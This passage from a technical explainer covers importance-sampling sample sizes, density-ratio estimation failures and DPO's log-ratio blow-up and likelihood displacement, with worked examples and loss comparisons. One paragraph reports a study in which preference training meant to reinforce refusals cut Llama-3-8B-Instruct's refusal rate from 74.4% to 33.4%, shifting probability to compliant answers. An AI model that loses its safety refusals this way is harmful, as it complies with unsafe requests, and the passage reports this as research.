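( E_q[ R² ] − 1 ) / n

The second moment of the ratio, E_q[R²], minus 1 is the chi-squared divergence. The mean squared error in this test is therefore that divergence divided by n, as Sanz-Alonso notes in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016). Since q × R equals p, the second moment is also the average of R over responses from the fine-tuned model, so most of it comes from the responses that training made far more likely.

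In the four-response example, the second moment is about 26, of which D contributes 25. With 100 reference samples, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.50, for a quantity whose true value is 1. About 90% of batches of 100 contain no D and give an estimate near 0.84, while about 9% contain D once and give an estimate near 2.4, so the distribution of estimates looks nothing like a bell curve with that standard deviation.

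The second moment is never smaller than exp(KL), and it can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives a formula for two normal distributions, in which the second moment is infinite when the target's variance is at least twice that of the sampling distribution. The mean squared error is then infinite for every sample size, although most estimates can still be close to the truth. Sample sizes based on the variance can therefore be much larger than necessary.

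### About exp(KL) samples

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, measure the average absolute error instead of the variance. Let L be KL(p ‖ q), and let n = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0. They prove that

average |estimate − truth| ≤ ‖f‖ × ( exp(−t/4) + 2 × √P( log R > L + t/2 ) )

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under p, and P is a probability for a response drawn from p. They also prove a converse. If n = exp(L − t) and f is 1 everywhere, the probability that the estimate reaches 1 − δ is at most

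exp(−t/2) + P( log R ≤ L − t/2 ) / (1 − δ)

for any δ between 0 and 1. Both bounds contain the probability that the log-ratio falls far from its mean. If the log-ratio concentrates, meaning that nearly all responses from p have a log-ratio close to L, those terms are small. About exp(KL) samples are then both necessary and sufficient. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for the version that divides by the sum of the weights, which a developer can use without knowing Z. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) reaches the same sample size by another route and also describes how the estimate behaves with fewer samples.

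If nearly every response from the fine-tuned model p has a log-ratio near L, the KL divergence is also about L, and the reference model q produces each of these responses about exp(L) times less often. Together, the responses have a probability near 1 under p and near exp(−L) under q, so it takes about exp(L), or exp(KL), draws from q to see even one.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the theorem with binomial distributions, and their case translates easily into text. Imagine a text made of 1,000 independent two-way choices. The reference model picks the first option 50% of the time, and the fine-tuned model picks it 60% of the time. Each choice adds

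0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201 nats

to the KL divergence, which comes to about 20 nats for the whole text. The exponential of that is about 5.6 × 10⁸ samples. The second moment is a product over choices, each with a factor of 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04, and 1.04 to the power 1,000 is about 10¹⁷.

| Case | KL in nats | Standard deviation of the log-ratio under p | exp(KL) | Second moment |
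|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four responses | 0.91 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 26 |
| 100 choices | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 51 |
| 1,000 choices | 20.1 | 6.3 | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2,000 choices | 40.3 | 8.9 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10³⁴ |

The two criteria differ by a factor of 200 million for the 1,000-choice text because of very rare texts. Most of the second moment comes from texts with around 692 first options. The fine-tuned model itself produces a text with that many only about once in a billion texts, so missing such texts barely changes the average of a score between 0 and 1.

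The figure of 5.6 × 10⁸ is also only a rough threshold. The log-ratio's standard deviation is 6.3 nats, so the sample size is about a million at one standard deviation below 20.1 nats and about 300 billion at one above. With 5.6 × 10⁸ samples, the average ratio would typically be about a third instead of 1, because the sample would contain few texts with more than 594 first options. Raising the average to about nine tenths would take roughly 6 × 10¹³ samples. The theorem requires the log-ratio's spread to be small only relative to its mean, and this holds better for longer texts because the mean grows in proportion to length while the standard deviation grows as its square root.

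Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to make their bounds tight, and at this length the bounds are very loose. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.3 when f is 1 takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ samples by their upper bound and about 10¹⁸ by the variance formula. The theorem gives the right rate of growth with length, but it isn't a practical way to choose n.

### Which criterion to use

Sanz-Alonso argues that the chi-squared divergence gives the sharper sample-size requirement whenever the second moment is finite. But in the supporting theorem, the quantity that too few samples estimate badly can be the average of the ratio itself. For the 1,000-choice text, that average under the fine-tuned model is 10¹⁷, and nearly all of it comes from the once-in-a-billion texts, so estimating it takes an enormous sample. A developer estimating an average politeness score needs far fewer samples.

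Sanz-Alonso and Wang come closer to that task by considering only quantities between −1 and 1. They report that, for any pair of distributions with a finite second moment, the mean squared error is at most four times the second moment divided by n. Their proof that a sample of this order is also necessary requires the variance of R under p to be smaller than the square of its mean. It does not cover the 1,000-choice text, where the variance is about 10¹⁵ times the squared mean. They acknowledge that the condition can fail in high dimensions, but cite numerical evidence that the sample size still has to grow with the second moment. For bounded quantities and long texts made of many small changes, exp(KL) seems the better guide.

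The two criteria can also agree. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) applies both to estimating very rare events in noisy physical systems. As the noise shrinks, the required sample size grows at the same rate under both criteria, but with different constants.

For the four responses, exp(KL) gives an estimate of two or three samples, which is far too low because the reference model produces D only once in a thousand draws. The log-ratio isn't concentrated around its mean of 0.91. Its standard deviation is 1.9, and its value for D is 5.06. In the theorem's upper bound, the term for large log-ratios stays at about 0.8 until n reaches roughly 10,000, when the bound drops to 0.13. The KL divergence can therefore be below one nat even when a response makes up 16% of the fine-tuned model's output and almost never appears in reference samples.

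### Can the samples show that there are too few?

Practitioners often check importance weights with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n when all the weights are the same and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than all the others combined. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that it is approximately n divided by the second moment, or about 4 for 100 reference samples in the four-response example. But a batch of 100 with no D has an effective sample size of about 56, so the check looks reassuring when the batch has missed the most important response.

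The variance has the same weakness when an analyst estimates it from the samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance is very likely to fall below it by some sample size, which is the same however far apart the two distributions are. In their example, 100 choices shift from 50% to 70%, and the estimated standard deviation stays fairly small up to a million samples, which is misleading about the actual error.

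They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight over many repeated batches. If that average is below a threshold such as 1%, the sample is probably large enough. Their counterexample, which closely resembles response D, pairs a uniform distribution over many points with a target that puts about half its mass on one of them. In the four-response example, two in three batches of 400 contain no D, and the largest weight in such a batch is about 0.9% of the total. Repeating the batches would expose D, but only because it adds more reference samples.

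Estimates of the KL divergence can also be too low. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, study an estimate computed from the normalized weights of N reference samples, which is log N minus the entropy of those weights. It can never exceed log N, so a million samples can't give more than 13.8 nats, even for the text whose true divergence is 20.1. In the four-response example, a batch of 100 with no D also gives too low an estimate, about 0.30 nats instead of 0.91. The estimate can be too high on average, but Phan and colleagues prove that the excess is less than log 2, or 0.69 nats, for every sample size. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15.

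A similar shortfall occurs in soft best-of-N, which approximates the optimal policy without training. The developer draws N responses from the reference model and returns one with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/beta). Phan and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is never further from the reference model, in KL divergence, than the optimal policy is. With N = 100, soft best-of-N returns D about 6% of the time, compared with 16% for the optimal policy. Too small a sample keeps the policy closer to the reference model here, because the method can't return a response that wasn't drawn.

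### Learning an unknown ratio

Rhodes and colleagues found that estimating a density ratio with a classifier fails when the two distributions are too easy to tell apart, because the classifier can then separate the samples almost perfectly even with a poor estimate of the ratio. They call the gap between such distributions a density chasm.

Their simplest experiment uses two bell curves centred at zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other a million times narrower. The KL divergence of the narrow curve from the broad one is about 13 nats. Rhodes and colleagues gave the classifier the correct form of the log-ratio,

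log R(x) = log(1,000,000) − a × x²

with only the coefficient a left to learn. They drew 10,000 samples and found the best a by searching a grid. The model could represent the true ratio, and the search ruled out poor optimization, yet the estimate was far from the truth. Only the finite sample could be responsible.

The true ratio drops below 1 about 0.000005 from the centre, but among 10,000 samples from the broad curve, the closest typically lies about 0.0001 away. With no samples in between, a value of a that is 100 times too small separates the two sets of samples as well as the true value does. Larger samples fill this gap slowly. In tests, an exponential increase in sample size reduced the error only linearly.

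Rhodes and colleagues saw the same failure when they used a least-squares classification loss and a loss with the same form as KLIEP. Changing the loss cannot add samples from the region that neither dataset covers.

The often-quoted limit of about 20 nats comes from a separate experiment, in which Rhodes and colleagues used 100,000 samples to estimate the density ratio between correlated and uncorrelated Gaussians in up to 320 dimensions. A single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats. Splitting the ratio into a product of smaller ones kept the estimates accurate up to 80 nats. The simpler experiment failed at 13 nats with fewer samples, so 20 nats is only a rule of thumb for that set-up.

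*Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024), drawing on earlier work, states that for a broad class of KL divergence estimates that rely on a learned ratio, the sample size times the variance is eventually at least exp(KL) − 1 as the sample grows. With a KL divergence of 20 nats and 100,000 samples, this bound corresponds to a standard deviation of about 70 nats, more than three times the divergence itself.

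### Kitazawa's bounds

Kitazawa (2024), in *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, asks how the error in the learned ratio depends on the KL divergence. To avoid a clash with the policy p, write k for the exponent in the title. The error is then

error_k = ( E_q[ |R⋆ − R|^k ] )^(1/k)

where R⋆ is the true ratio and R the estimate. For k = 1 this is the mean absolute error, and for k = 2 the root mean square error. With d-dimensional data and a large number n of samples, Kitazawa's lower bound on the average error has the form

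n^(−1/d) × ( exp( KL × (k − 1)/k − 1 ) / S − K × W )

S limits how fast the log-ratio changes from point to point, K limits the slope of the estimate, and W is the width of the region that contains the data. For k = 2, adding ten nats to the KL divergence multiplies the exponential term by about 150. For k = 1, that term does not depend on the KL divergence.

The exponential comes from the size of the ratio itself. Kitazawa's proof first bounds the error by a multiple of the ratio's own k-th moment and then uses the fact that

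( E_q[ R⋆^k ] )^(1/k) ≥ exp( KL × (k − 1)/k )

If a method's estimate of the density ratio were always off by 10%, its absolute error would grow exponentially with the KL divergence, but its error on the log scale would stay near 0.1 nats.

Kitazawa's lower bound also assumes that the log-ratio is bi-Lipschitz, which real data can't satisfy. This condition means that the difference in log-ratio between any two points is at most S times their distance and at least their distance divided by S. The minimum difference forces every two points to have different log-ratios. No continuous real-valued function can do that on a region with two or more dimensions, and the theorem is for three or more. An estimate that follows a steep ratio must also be steep itself, so the subtracted term K × W can cancel the exponential one. Kitazawa's upper bound avoids the impossible requirement because it only limits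 how fast the log-ratio changes.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the lower bound. Kitazawa trained six-layer networks on five-dimensional data, with 10,000 samples per dataset, 100 datasets per setting and KL divergences from 1 to 14 nats. The error for k = 2 and k = 3 rose steeply with the divergence, while the error for k = 1 rose only mildly. Two loss functions gave the same pattern.

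Much of this is predictable from simple facts about the ratio. For the single bell curves in the main test, the root mean square of the true ratio rises from about 2.7 at 1 nat to about 1.2 million at 14 nats. The mean ratio is always 1, so the mean absolute error of an estimate that also averages 1 can't exceed 2. The theorems assume a bounded region, but the bell curves extend without limit, so the tests don't check the theorems under the conditions they assume. In further tests at 3 nats with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, all three errors grew with the dimension.

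### Do these results apply to language models?

The variance formula and Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem apply directly to the averaging problem, because they hold for text as well as for continuous data. The main difficulty is length, because the weight of a response is a product of token ratios. *VESPO* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning on responses from an older or slightly different policy, observes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with the number of tokens. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) likewise treats the exact gradient for whole responses as usually unworkable, because response probabilities have a large range and high variance.

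*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) deals with this by replacing the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. Otherwise, changes in a few tokens can make a whole response's weight fluctuate dramatically. In a 1,000-choice text with 600 first options, the geometric mean is 1.02 and the true weight is 5.6 × 10⁸. A 2,000-choice text with the same proportions also gets 1.02, although its true weight is about 3 × 10¹⁷. *VESPO* calls this a bias that depends on length. The geometric mean makes training more stable, but it is no longer an importance weight, so averages computed with it do not estimate averages under the fine-tuned model.

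Developers who have both models can often avoid the averaging problem by generating texts from the fine-tuned model and averaging the exact log-ratios. In the 1,000-choice example, 100 such texts estimate the KL divergence of 20.1 nats with a standard error of 0.63. Reweighting reference samples would take hundreds of millions of texts or more to approach that precision. The need for exp(KL) samples arises when developers use samples from one model to estimate an average under another, so it doesn't apply to a KL penalty computed on the fine-tuned model's own responses.

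The log scale also changes what counts as a large error. DPO uses differences between log-ratios, so halving the estimate for D from 158 to 79 produces the same error, 0.69 nats, as halving the estimate for A from 0.39 to 0.20. On Kitazawa's root mean square scale, the error on D is about 16 times as large as the error on A, even after weighting by how often the reference model produces each response. The exponential growth Kitazawa describes is therefore of little use for predicting errors in log-ratios.

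KL divergence can also exaggerate the difficulty for long responses. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the ratio between a data distribution and a pretrained model, which plays the same role here as the ratio between the optimal policy and its reference. The paper measures the share of the data distribution for which this ratio is at least N, and shows that this share determines how well the best of about N samples can do. The share depends on the upper tail of the log-ratio, but KL divergence gives only the mean. An estimate based on the mean alone puts the sample size needed to bring the share down to ε at about exp(KL/ε). For the 1,000-choice text and a share of 10%, that estimate is around 10⁸⁷, but an exact calculation gives about 2 × 10¹².

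Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph reasoning task with answers of different lengths. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while the share of poorly covered answers did not depend on length. In their simplest theoretical case, if a rare outcome never appears in the training data, a model fitted to the observed frequencies gives it probability zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. The poorly covered share is only the probability of that outcome.

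The results on learning an unknown ratio are harder to transfer. Kitazawa's bounds assume a continuous, bounded region with a distance between points, and text has no natural distance of this kind. The proofs also compare each point with its nearest neighbour in the sample, but a language model shares its parameters across all prompts, so a comparison of two answers about cooking can change its log-ratios for answers about chemistry. Sharing parameters can help when the shared structure is right, but it doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The one-parameter classifier that Rhodes and colleagues tested had the correct form and used the same parameter for every point, and it still failed at 13 nats.

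A similar problem arises with preference data. Suppose the reference model writes both responses in each of 10,000 pairs, annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, beta is 1, and the policy can adjust the probability of each of the four responses freely. D appears in about 20 of the pairs. It loses in only about one in 95,000 of all pairs sampled this way, so in nine such datasets out of ten it wins every comparison with another response. The DPO loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as D's probability approaches 1, although the optimal policy produces D only 16% of the time. In practice, developers stop training long before that point, and shared parameters limit how much one response's probability can change on its own. The final log-ratio of a response like D therefore depends on the learning rate, the stopping point and the network's structure as much as on the annotators'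 choices.

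## What happens where the two distributions barely overlap?

In a small dataset, a rare response like D can win every comparison it appears in, and then no finite log-ratio minimizes the DPO loss. This is normal in real preference data, because most responses appear only once.

Rounding aside, a policy and its reference model can't have a support mismatch in the strict sense, where one gives zero probability to a response the other can produce. Both compute token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are never zero, so every token has some probability, and so does every response.

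Samples from the two distributions can be disjoint even when their supports are identical. If each of 200 tokens is an even choice between two options, two independent responses to the same prompt will match with probability 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A preferred response in a dataset will therefore almost never also appear as a rejected one, unless it is very short. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, suggest that preferred and non-preferred responses probably have different supports, but samples of text would rarely overlap even without that difference.

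### How an estimated ratio runs off to infinity

To illustrate the problem, Kitazawa uses the whole numbers from 1 to some limit as the denominator samples and the whole numbers that follow as the numerator samples. The two sets don't overlap, so a flexible model can choose its estimate separately on each. For example, it could estimate the ratio as M on every numerator sample and 1/M on every denominator sample.

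| M | LSIF loss | KLIEP loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| 100 | −100 | −4.6 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −13.8 | 0.000002 |
| Limit | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |

All three losses keep falling as M grows, whatever the true ratio is. The true ratio could even be 1 everywhere, with both sets drawn from the same distribution over a very large range of numbers.

The logistic loss can't fall below zero, but it approaches zero only as the estimated ratio becomes infinite, so this limit doesn't stop the estimate from growing. The gradient also shrinks as the ratio grows, which slows the growth but doesn't reverse it. *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation* (Kitazawa, 2024) proposes a loss designed to have a lower limit, but it too approaches that limit only as the estimate becomes infinite. In tests, this loss made optimization more stable but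 didn't significantly improve root mean square error over a KL-based loss. The usual fix is to stop training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise, and Kitazawa's error bounds assume this kind of early stopping.

Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call the problem train-loss hacking. Unlike the density chasm, it can occur even when the distributions are close. In one test, the distributions were 50-dimensional Gaussians with a KL divergence of only half a nat. A neural network trained with LSIF on 1,000 samples from each had a mean squared error of 8.7. Estimating the ratio as 1 everywhere would have given about 1.7.

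An obvious remedy is to cap the network's output, but Kato and Teshima found that the estimate then tends to stick to the cap. They propose changing the loss instead. Suppose the true ratio never exceeds some known limit, and choose a constant C smaller than 1 divided by that limit. The denominator's density is then at least C times the numerator's everywhere. For any non-negative quantity, the average over the denominator minus C times the average over the numerator can't be negative, although in a finite sample it can be. The corrected loss replaces such negative values with zero. For LSIF it is

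−(average of R − C × R²/2 over numerator samples) + max( 0, ½ × average of R² over denominator samples − (C/2) × average of R² over numerator samples )

With C at one third, an estimate of 100 on the numerator samples and 0 on the others now has a loss of about 1,567 instead of −100. The loss is lowest when the estimate on the numerator samples is 1/C, or 3. If the two sets of samples are disjoint, a fully flexible model would still reach that limit on the numerator samples, but lowering the other estimates all the way to zero would no longer reduce the loss further.

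The correction helped when the uncorrected network was doing badly. When the ratio was used to pick out airplane photographs, the correction raised the chance of ranking an airplane above another image from 0.75 to 0.93. On handwritten digits, the uncorrected network was already nearly perfect. In the 50-dimensional test, the best setting of C cut the error from 8.7 to 1.6, which is barely better than estimating the ratio as 1 everywhere. The correction prevents very large errors, but it can't supply information missing from a small sample.

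### The same blow-up in DPO

In DPO, fine-tuning should multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by the annotators' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/beta. This factor is very large when beta is small.

| Annotators preferring w to l | Change in odds at beta 1 | Change in odds at beta 0.1 | Gap in log-ratios at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 | 4.1 nats |
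| 75% | 3 | 59,000 | 11 nats |
| 90% | 9 | 3.5 billion | 22 nats |
| 99% | 99 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 46 nats |
| 100%, or a single label | infinite | infinite | infinite |

For long responses, the finite entries are less extreme than they look. If two responses have 200 tokens each, making each token of the preferred one about 5.6% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5.3% less likely produces a factor of 3.5 billion.

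The last row is the main problem because a pair with only one label always has a unanimous observed preference, whether annotators would have split 99 to 1 or 51 to 49. If they would split 60 to 40, the label favours the less popular response 40% of the time, and an infinite gap in the wrong direction then minimises the loss. More labels help mainly with close calls, because five labels all agree about 9% of the time on a 60:40 pair but 59% of the time on a 90:10 pair.

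Reducing the loss takes ever larger changes to the policy. Once a pair's loss is small, cutting it to a tenth requires widening the gap by another 2.3 nats at beta 1, or 23 nats at beta 0.1. When the labels are unanimous, beta affects only how quickly the gap grows, even though it is supposed to hold the policy close to the reference model.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the model ratio for a response can't exceed 1 divided by its reference probability. For D, which has a reference probability of 0.001, the limit is 1,000, or a log-ratio of 6.9 nats. For a response of 200 tokens with reference probability 0.5 each, the limit is 139 nats. The log-ratio has no lower limit, because the model's probability for a response can get arbitrarily close to 0. An infinite gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses must therefore come from the rejected response's log-ratio going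 to minus infinity.

Even a finite target can have this effect. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer C to B and beta is 0.1. The target then requires the odds of C over B to rise by a factor of 3.5 billion. C's probability starts at 0.099, so it can grow at most about tenfold. Training therefore has to cut B's probability from 0.3 to less than one in a billion, even though 10% of annotators prefer B.

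### Preferred responses can lose probability too

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) work out which policies minimize the DPO loss when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. For any positive beta, the loss approaches its minimum exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero while every preferred response keeps some probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to any response that wasn't rejected, including responses that are not in the data.

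In the four-response example, suppose the only data is one label preferring C to B, and beta is 0.1. Consider a policy that gives B a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, C 0.001 and D nearly all the rest. The preferred response, C, is a hundred times less likely under this policy than under the reference model, but the loss is only about 1.8 millionths. Moving nearly all of D's probability to C would lower the loss only to 0.9 millionths.

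Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are simplistic but think real training is close to them, since datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. Reusing responses in several pairs doesn't necessarily stop the loss from pushing a response's probability towards zero. If G beats F and H beats G, this still happens to F, because F never wins. In a Bradley–Terry model, all the differences in reward are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other.

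Training can also make the preferred response less likely when the policy can't adjust each response separately. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently of the others. For example, such a model might have a vocabulary of five equally likely words and be trained to prefer "the film was good" to "the film was bad". The two sentences differ in one word, so training raises the score of "good" and lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount. Once each score has moved by 3, the probability of "the film was good" has fallen from 0.0016 to 0.00007, while that of "good good good good" has risen from 0.0016 to 0.57. The loss has fallen even though more than half the probability is now on text that nobody would prefer. Real language models take context into account, so this example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict their behaviour.

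### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study what happens to the lost probability in real language models. They call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of preferred responses falls while the training loss also falls. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

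The simplest experiment by Razin and colleagues rules out most other explanations. The model reads a statement and answers with a single token whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

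| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of sure, Maybe, No, Never |

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, called a hidden embedding, and each token as another vector. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This raises the score of any token whose vector points in that direction, even if the token appears nowhere in the data.

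A one-dimensional example shows how Yes can come out ahead when the comparison is between No and Never. The tokens lie on a scale from negative to positive, and the hidden embedding moves by 2 in the direction of No minus Never, which is positive.

| Token | Position on the scale | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| No | −1 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Maybe | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
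| Yes | 1 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The odds of "No" to "Never" rise from 17 to about 126, so the loss falls as intended. The subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, so only the difference between them guides the update.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the hidden embeddings along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. In their experiments, this score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

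In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response's probability.

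Fisch and colleagues describe endpoints that the loss permits, while Razin and colleagues show where gradient steps lead in practice, long before any ratio is infinite. Later work agrees that probability moves to responses outside the pair but finds different patterns. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which preferred responses became more likely, as intended, but so did a non-preferred output that was already likely before DPO. It also includes a theorem that identifies such outputs as the most likely to gain probability when the preferred response loses it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise describes probability concentrating on outputs the model was already confident in, while unlikely responses are suppressed most severely.

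The log-ratio stays small when an already likely response becomes more likely. If a response's probability rises from 0.6 under the reference model to nearly 1 under the policy, the policy produces almost nothing else, yet the log-ratio is only about 0.51. Looking for large positive log-ratios would miss this kind of collapse.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests a single gradient step. The step raised the probability of the preferred response and its close paraphrases, lowered that of the rejected response, and hardly affected unrelated responses. The paper suggests this spillover to paraphrases as a possible cause of displacement. That would fit the CHES results, because when the two responses in a pair are near-paraphrases, lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other.

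Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty applies only to responses in the dataset. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as every response in the data, the optimal policy for this objective gives each response in the data at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability.

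If the data cover only B and C and beta is 1, that optimal policy produces D 99.86% of the time. Its log-ratios are −6 for B and −5 for C, and this difference of 1 fits a 73% preference for C perfectly. The proof shows that this policy fits the labels as well as the optimum of the original objective does, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

### Giving the log-ratio a finite target

Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate reward model first. The policy then learns to match the differences between that model's rewards, using the squared loss

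( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − beta × [ log( p(y₁)/q(y₁) ) − log( p(y₂)/q(y₂) ) ] )²

A reward difference of 2.2, which corresponds to 90:10 odds, gives a gap of 22 nats at beta 0.1, and a larger gap raises the loss. The method also works on unlabeled pairs, so a developer can cover many more responses.

Using a separate reward model mostly moves the problem to that model. If the reward model is flexible and is trained on one label per pair, training still pushes its reward differences toward infinity. They stay finite because developers stop the training or regularize the model. The practical advantage is that developers can do this without also deciding how far the policy moves.

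A second version adds a penalty proportional to KL(q ‖ p), which averages over the reference model's responses and becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability. Fisch and colleagues tested both ideas on summaries of Reddit posts, using training sets in which they controlled how often the longer summary won. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, every method that learned from reward models beat DPO. Adding the penalty to DPO alone brought no benefit over those methods. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without an artificial bias, the gain was small. A policy trained on several reward models won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

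Pipano and colleagues instead replace the penalty with SquaredPO, which scores a response by beta × log(R)/R, where R is the model ratio. This divides beta by the ratio, so if a preferred response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its effective beta becomes ten times larger and a further fall is penalized more. They report competitive performance and less displacement than with DPO. But log(R)/R peaks when R is about 2.7 and then declines. At D's target ratio of 158, the score would be lower than at a ratio of 1.1, so the method does not reward making a rare, excellent response much more likely.

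### Gradient spikes

DDRO, which learns from verdicts on single responses and aims to reproduce the distribution of preferred responses, has a similar problem. Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient in early experiments. These can come from the loss on non-preferred responses. When annotators like half of the reference model's responses, this loss is −log(2 − R) plus a constant, where R is the model ratio, so the gradient goes to infinity as R approaches 2. For a long response, tiny increases in each token's probability are enough to bring R to 2, and training on other responses can easily cause them.

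The log-sigmoid function that Higuchi and Suzuki added to suppress these spikes removed DDRO's consistency guarantee. They also expected it to keep the policy near the reference model, but when Takahashi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DDRO, they found that the log-ratios of both preferred and non-preferred responses moved substantially. The method's KL penalty couldn't prevent this because Higuchi and Suzuki leave it out of the gradient to keep training stable.

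The table compares the gradients with those of relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), which Takahashi and colleagues propose as a replacement. Each entry is the factor that multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability. Negative values make the response more likely, and positive values less likely. Annotators again like half of the responses.

| Model ratio | Non-preferred: DDRO | Non-preferred: DDRO with log-sigmoid | Non-preferred: RDRO | Preferred: DDRO | Preferred: DDRO with log-sigmoid | Preferred: RDRO |
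|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.33 | −1 | −0.49 | −0.02 |
| 1.99 | 199 | 0.99 | 0.33 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.002 |
| 10 | undefined | undefined | 0.45 | −1 | −0.83 | 0.36 |

The log-sigmoid function removes the spike, but it barely pushes up the probability of a preferred response that has become very unlikely, while strongly pushing up the probability of one that is already ten times too likely. This may explain the large movements in Takahashi and colleagues' measurements.

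### A ratio with a ceiling

RDRO keeps DDRO's assumption that the reference model is a mixture of preferred and non-preferred responses. Takahashi and colleagues write alpha for the preferred share. They estimate the relative density ratio

p₊/( alpha × p₊ + (1 − alpha) × p₋ )

where p₊ and p₋ are again the distributions of preferred and non-preferred responses. This ratio can't exceed 1/alpha, whereas the one that DDRO fits, p₋/p₊, has no upper limit. Under the mixture assumption the denominator is the reference model, so the policy's estimate of the ratio is simply the model ratio R. With the logistic loss from the Bregman family, the two loss terms are

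preferred: (1 + alpha) × log(1 + R) − log R

non-preferred: (1 − alpha) × log(1 + R)

The multipliers of the gradient follow by differentiation:

preferred: (1 + alpha) × R/(1 + R) − 1

non-preferred: (1 − alpha) × R/(1 + R)

The first lies between −1 and alpha and the second between 0 and 1 − alpha, so no single response can dominate an update through its ratio. The first is zero when R equals 1/alpha. Training makes a preferred response more likely when R is below that value and less likely when R is above it. The preferred term also goes to infinity as R approaches zero, so a policy can't achieve a low loss by making preferred and non-preferred responses less likely together.

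This is the same loss as Kato and Teshima's corrected logistic loss with C set to alpha. They need to replace negative values with zero because they estimate a difference between two samples. RDRO doesn't need this correction because the labels directly supply that difference as the average over non-preferred responses, which can't be negative.

The similarity also points to a weakness. If every response appears once and the model can fit each one separately, the loss is lowest when every preferred response has a ratio of exactly 1/alpha and every non-preferred one has a ratio of zero. The estimate no longer diverges, but it equals its upper bound for every preferred response, so a slightly better response gets the same ratio as a much better one. Any finer distinction has to come from what the network shares between responses.

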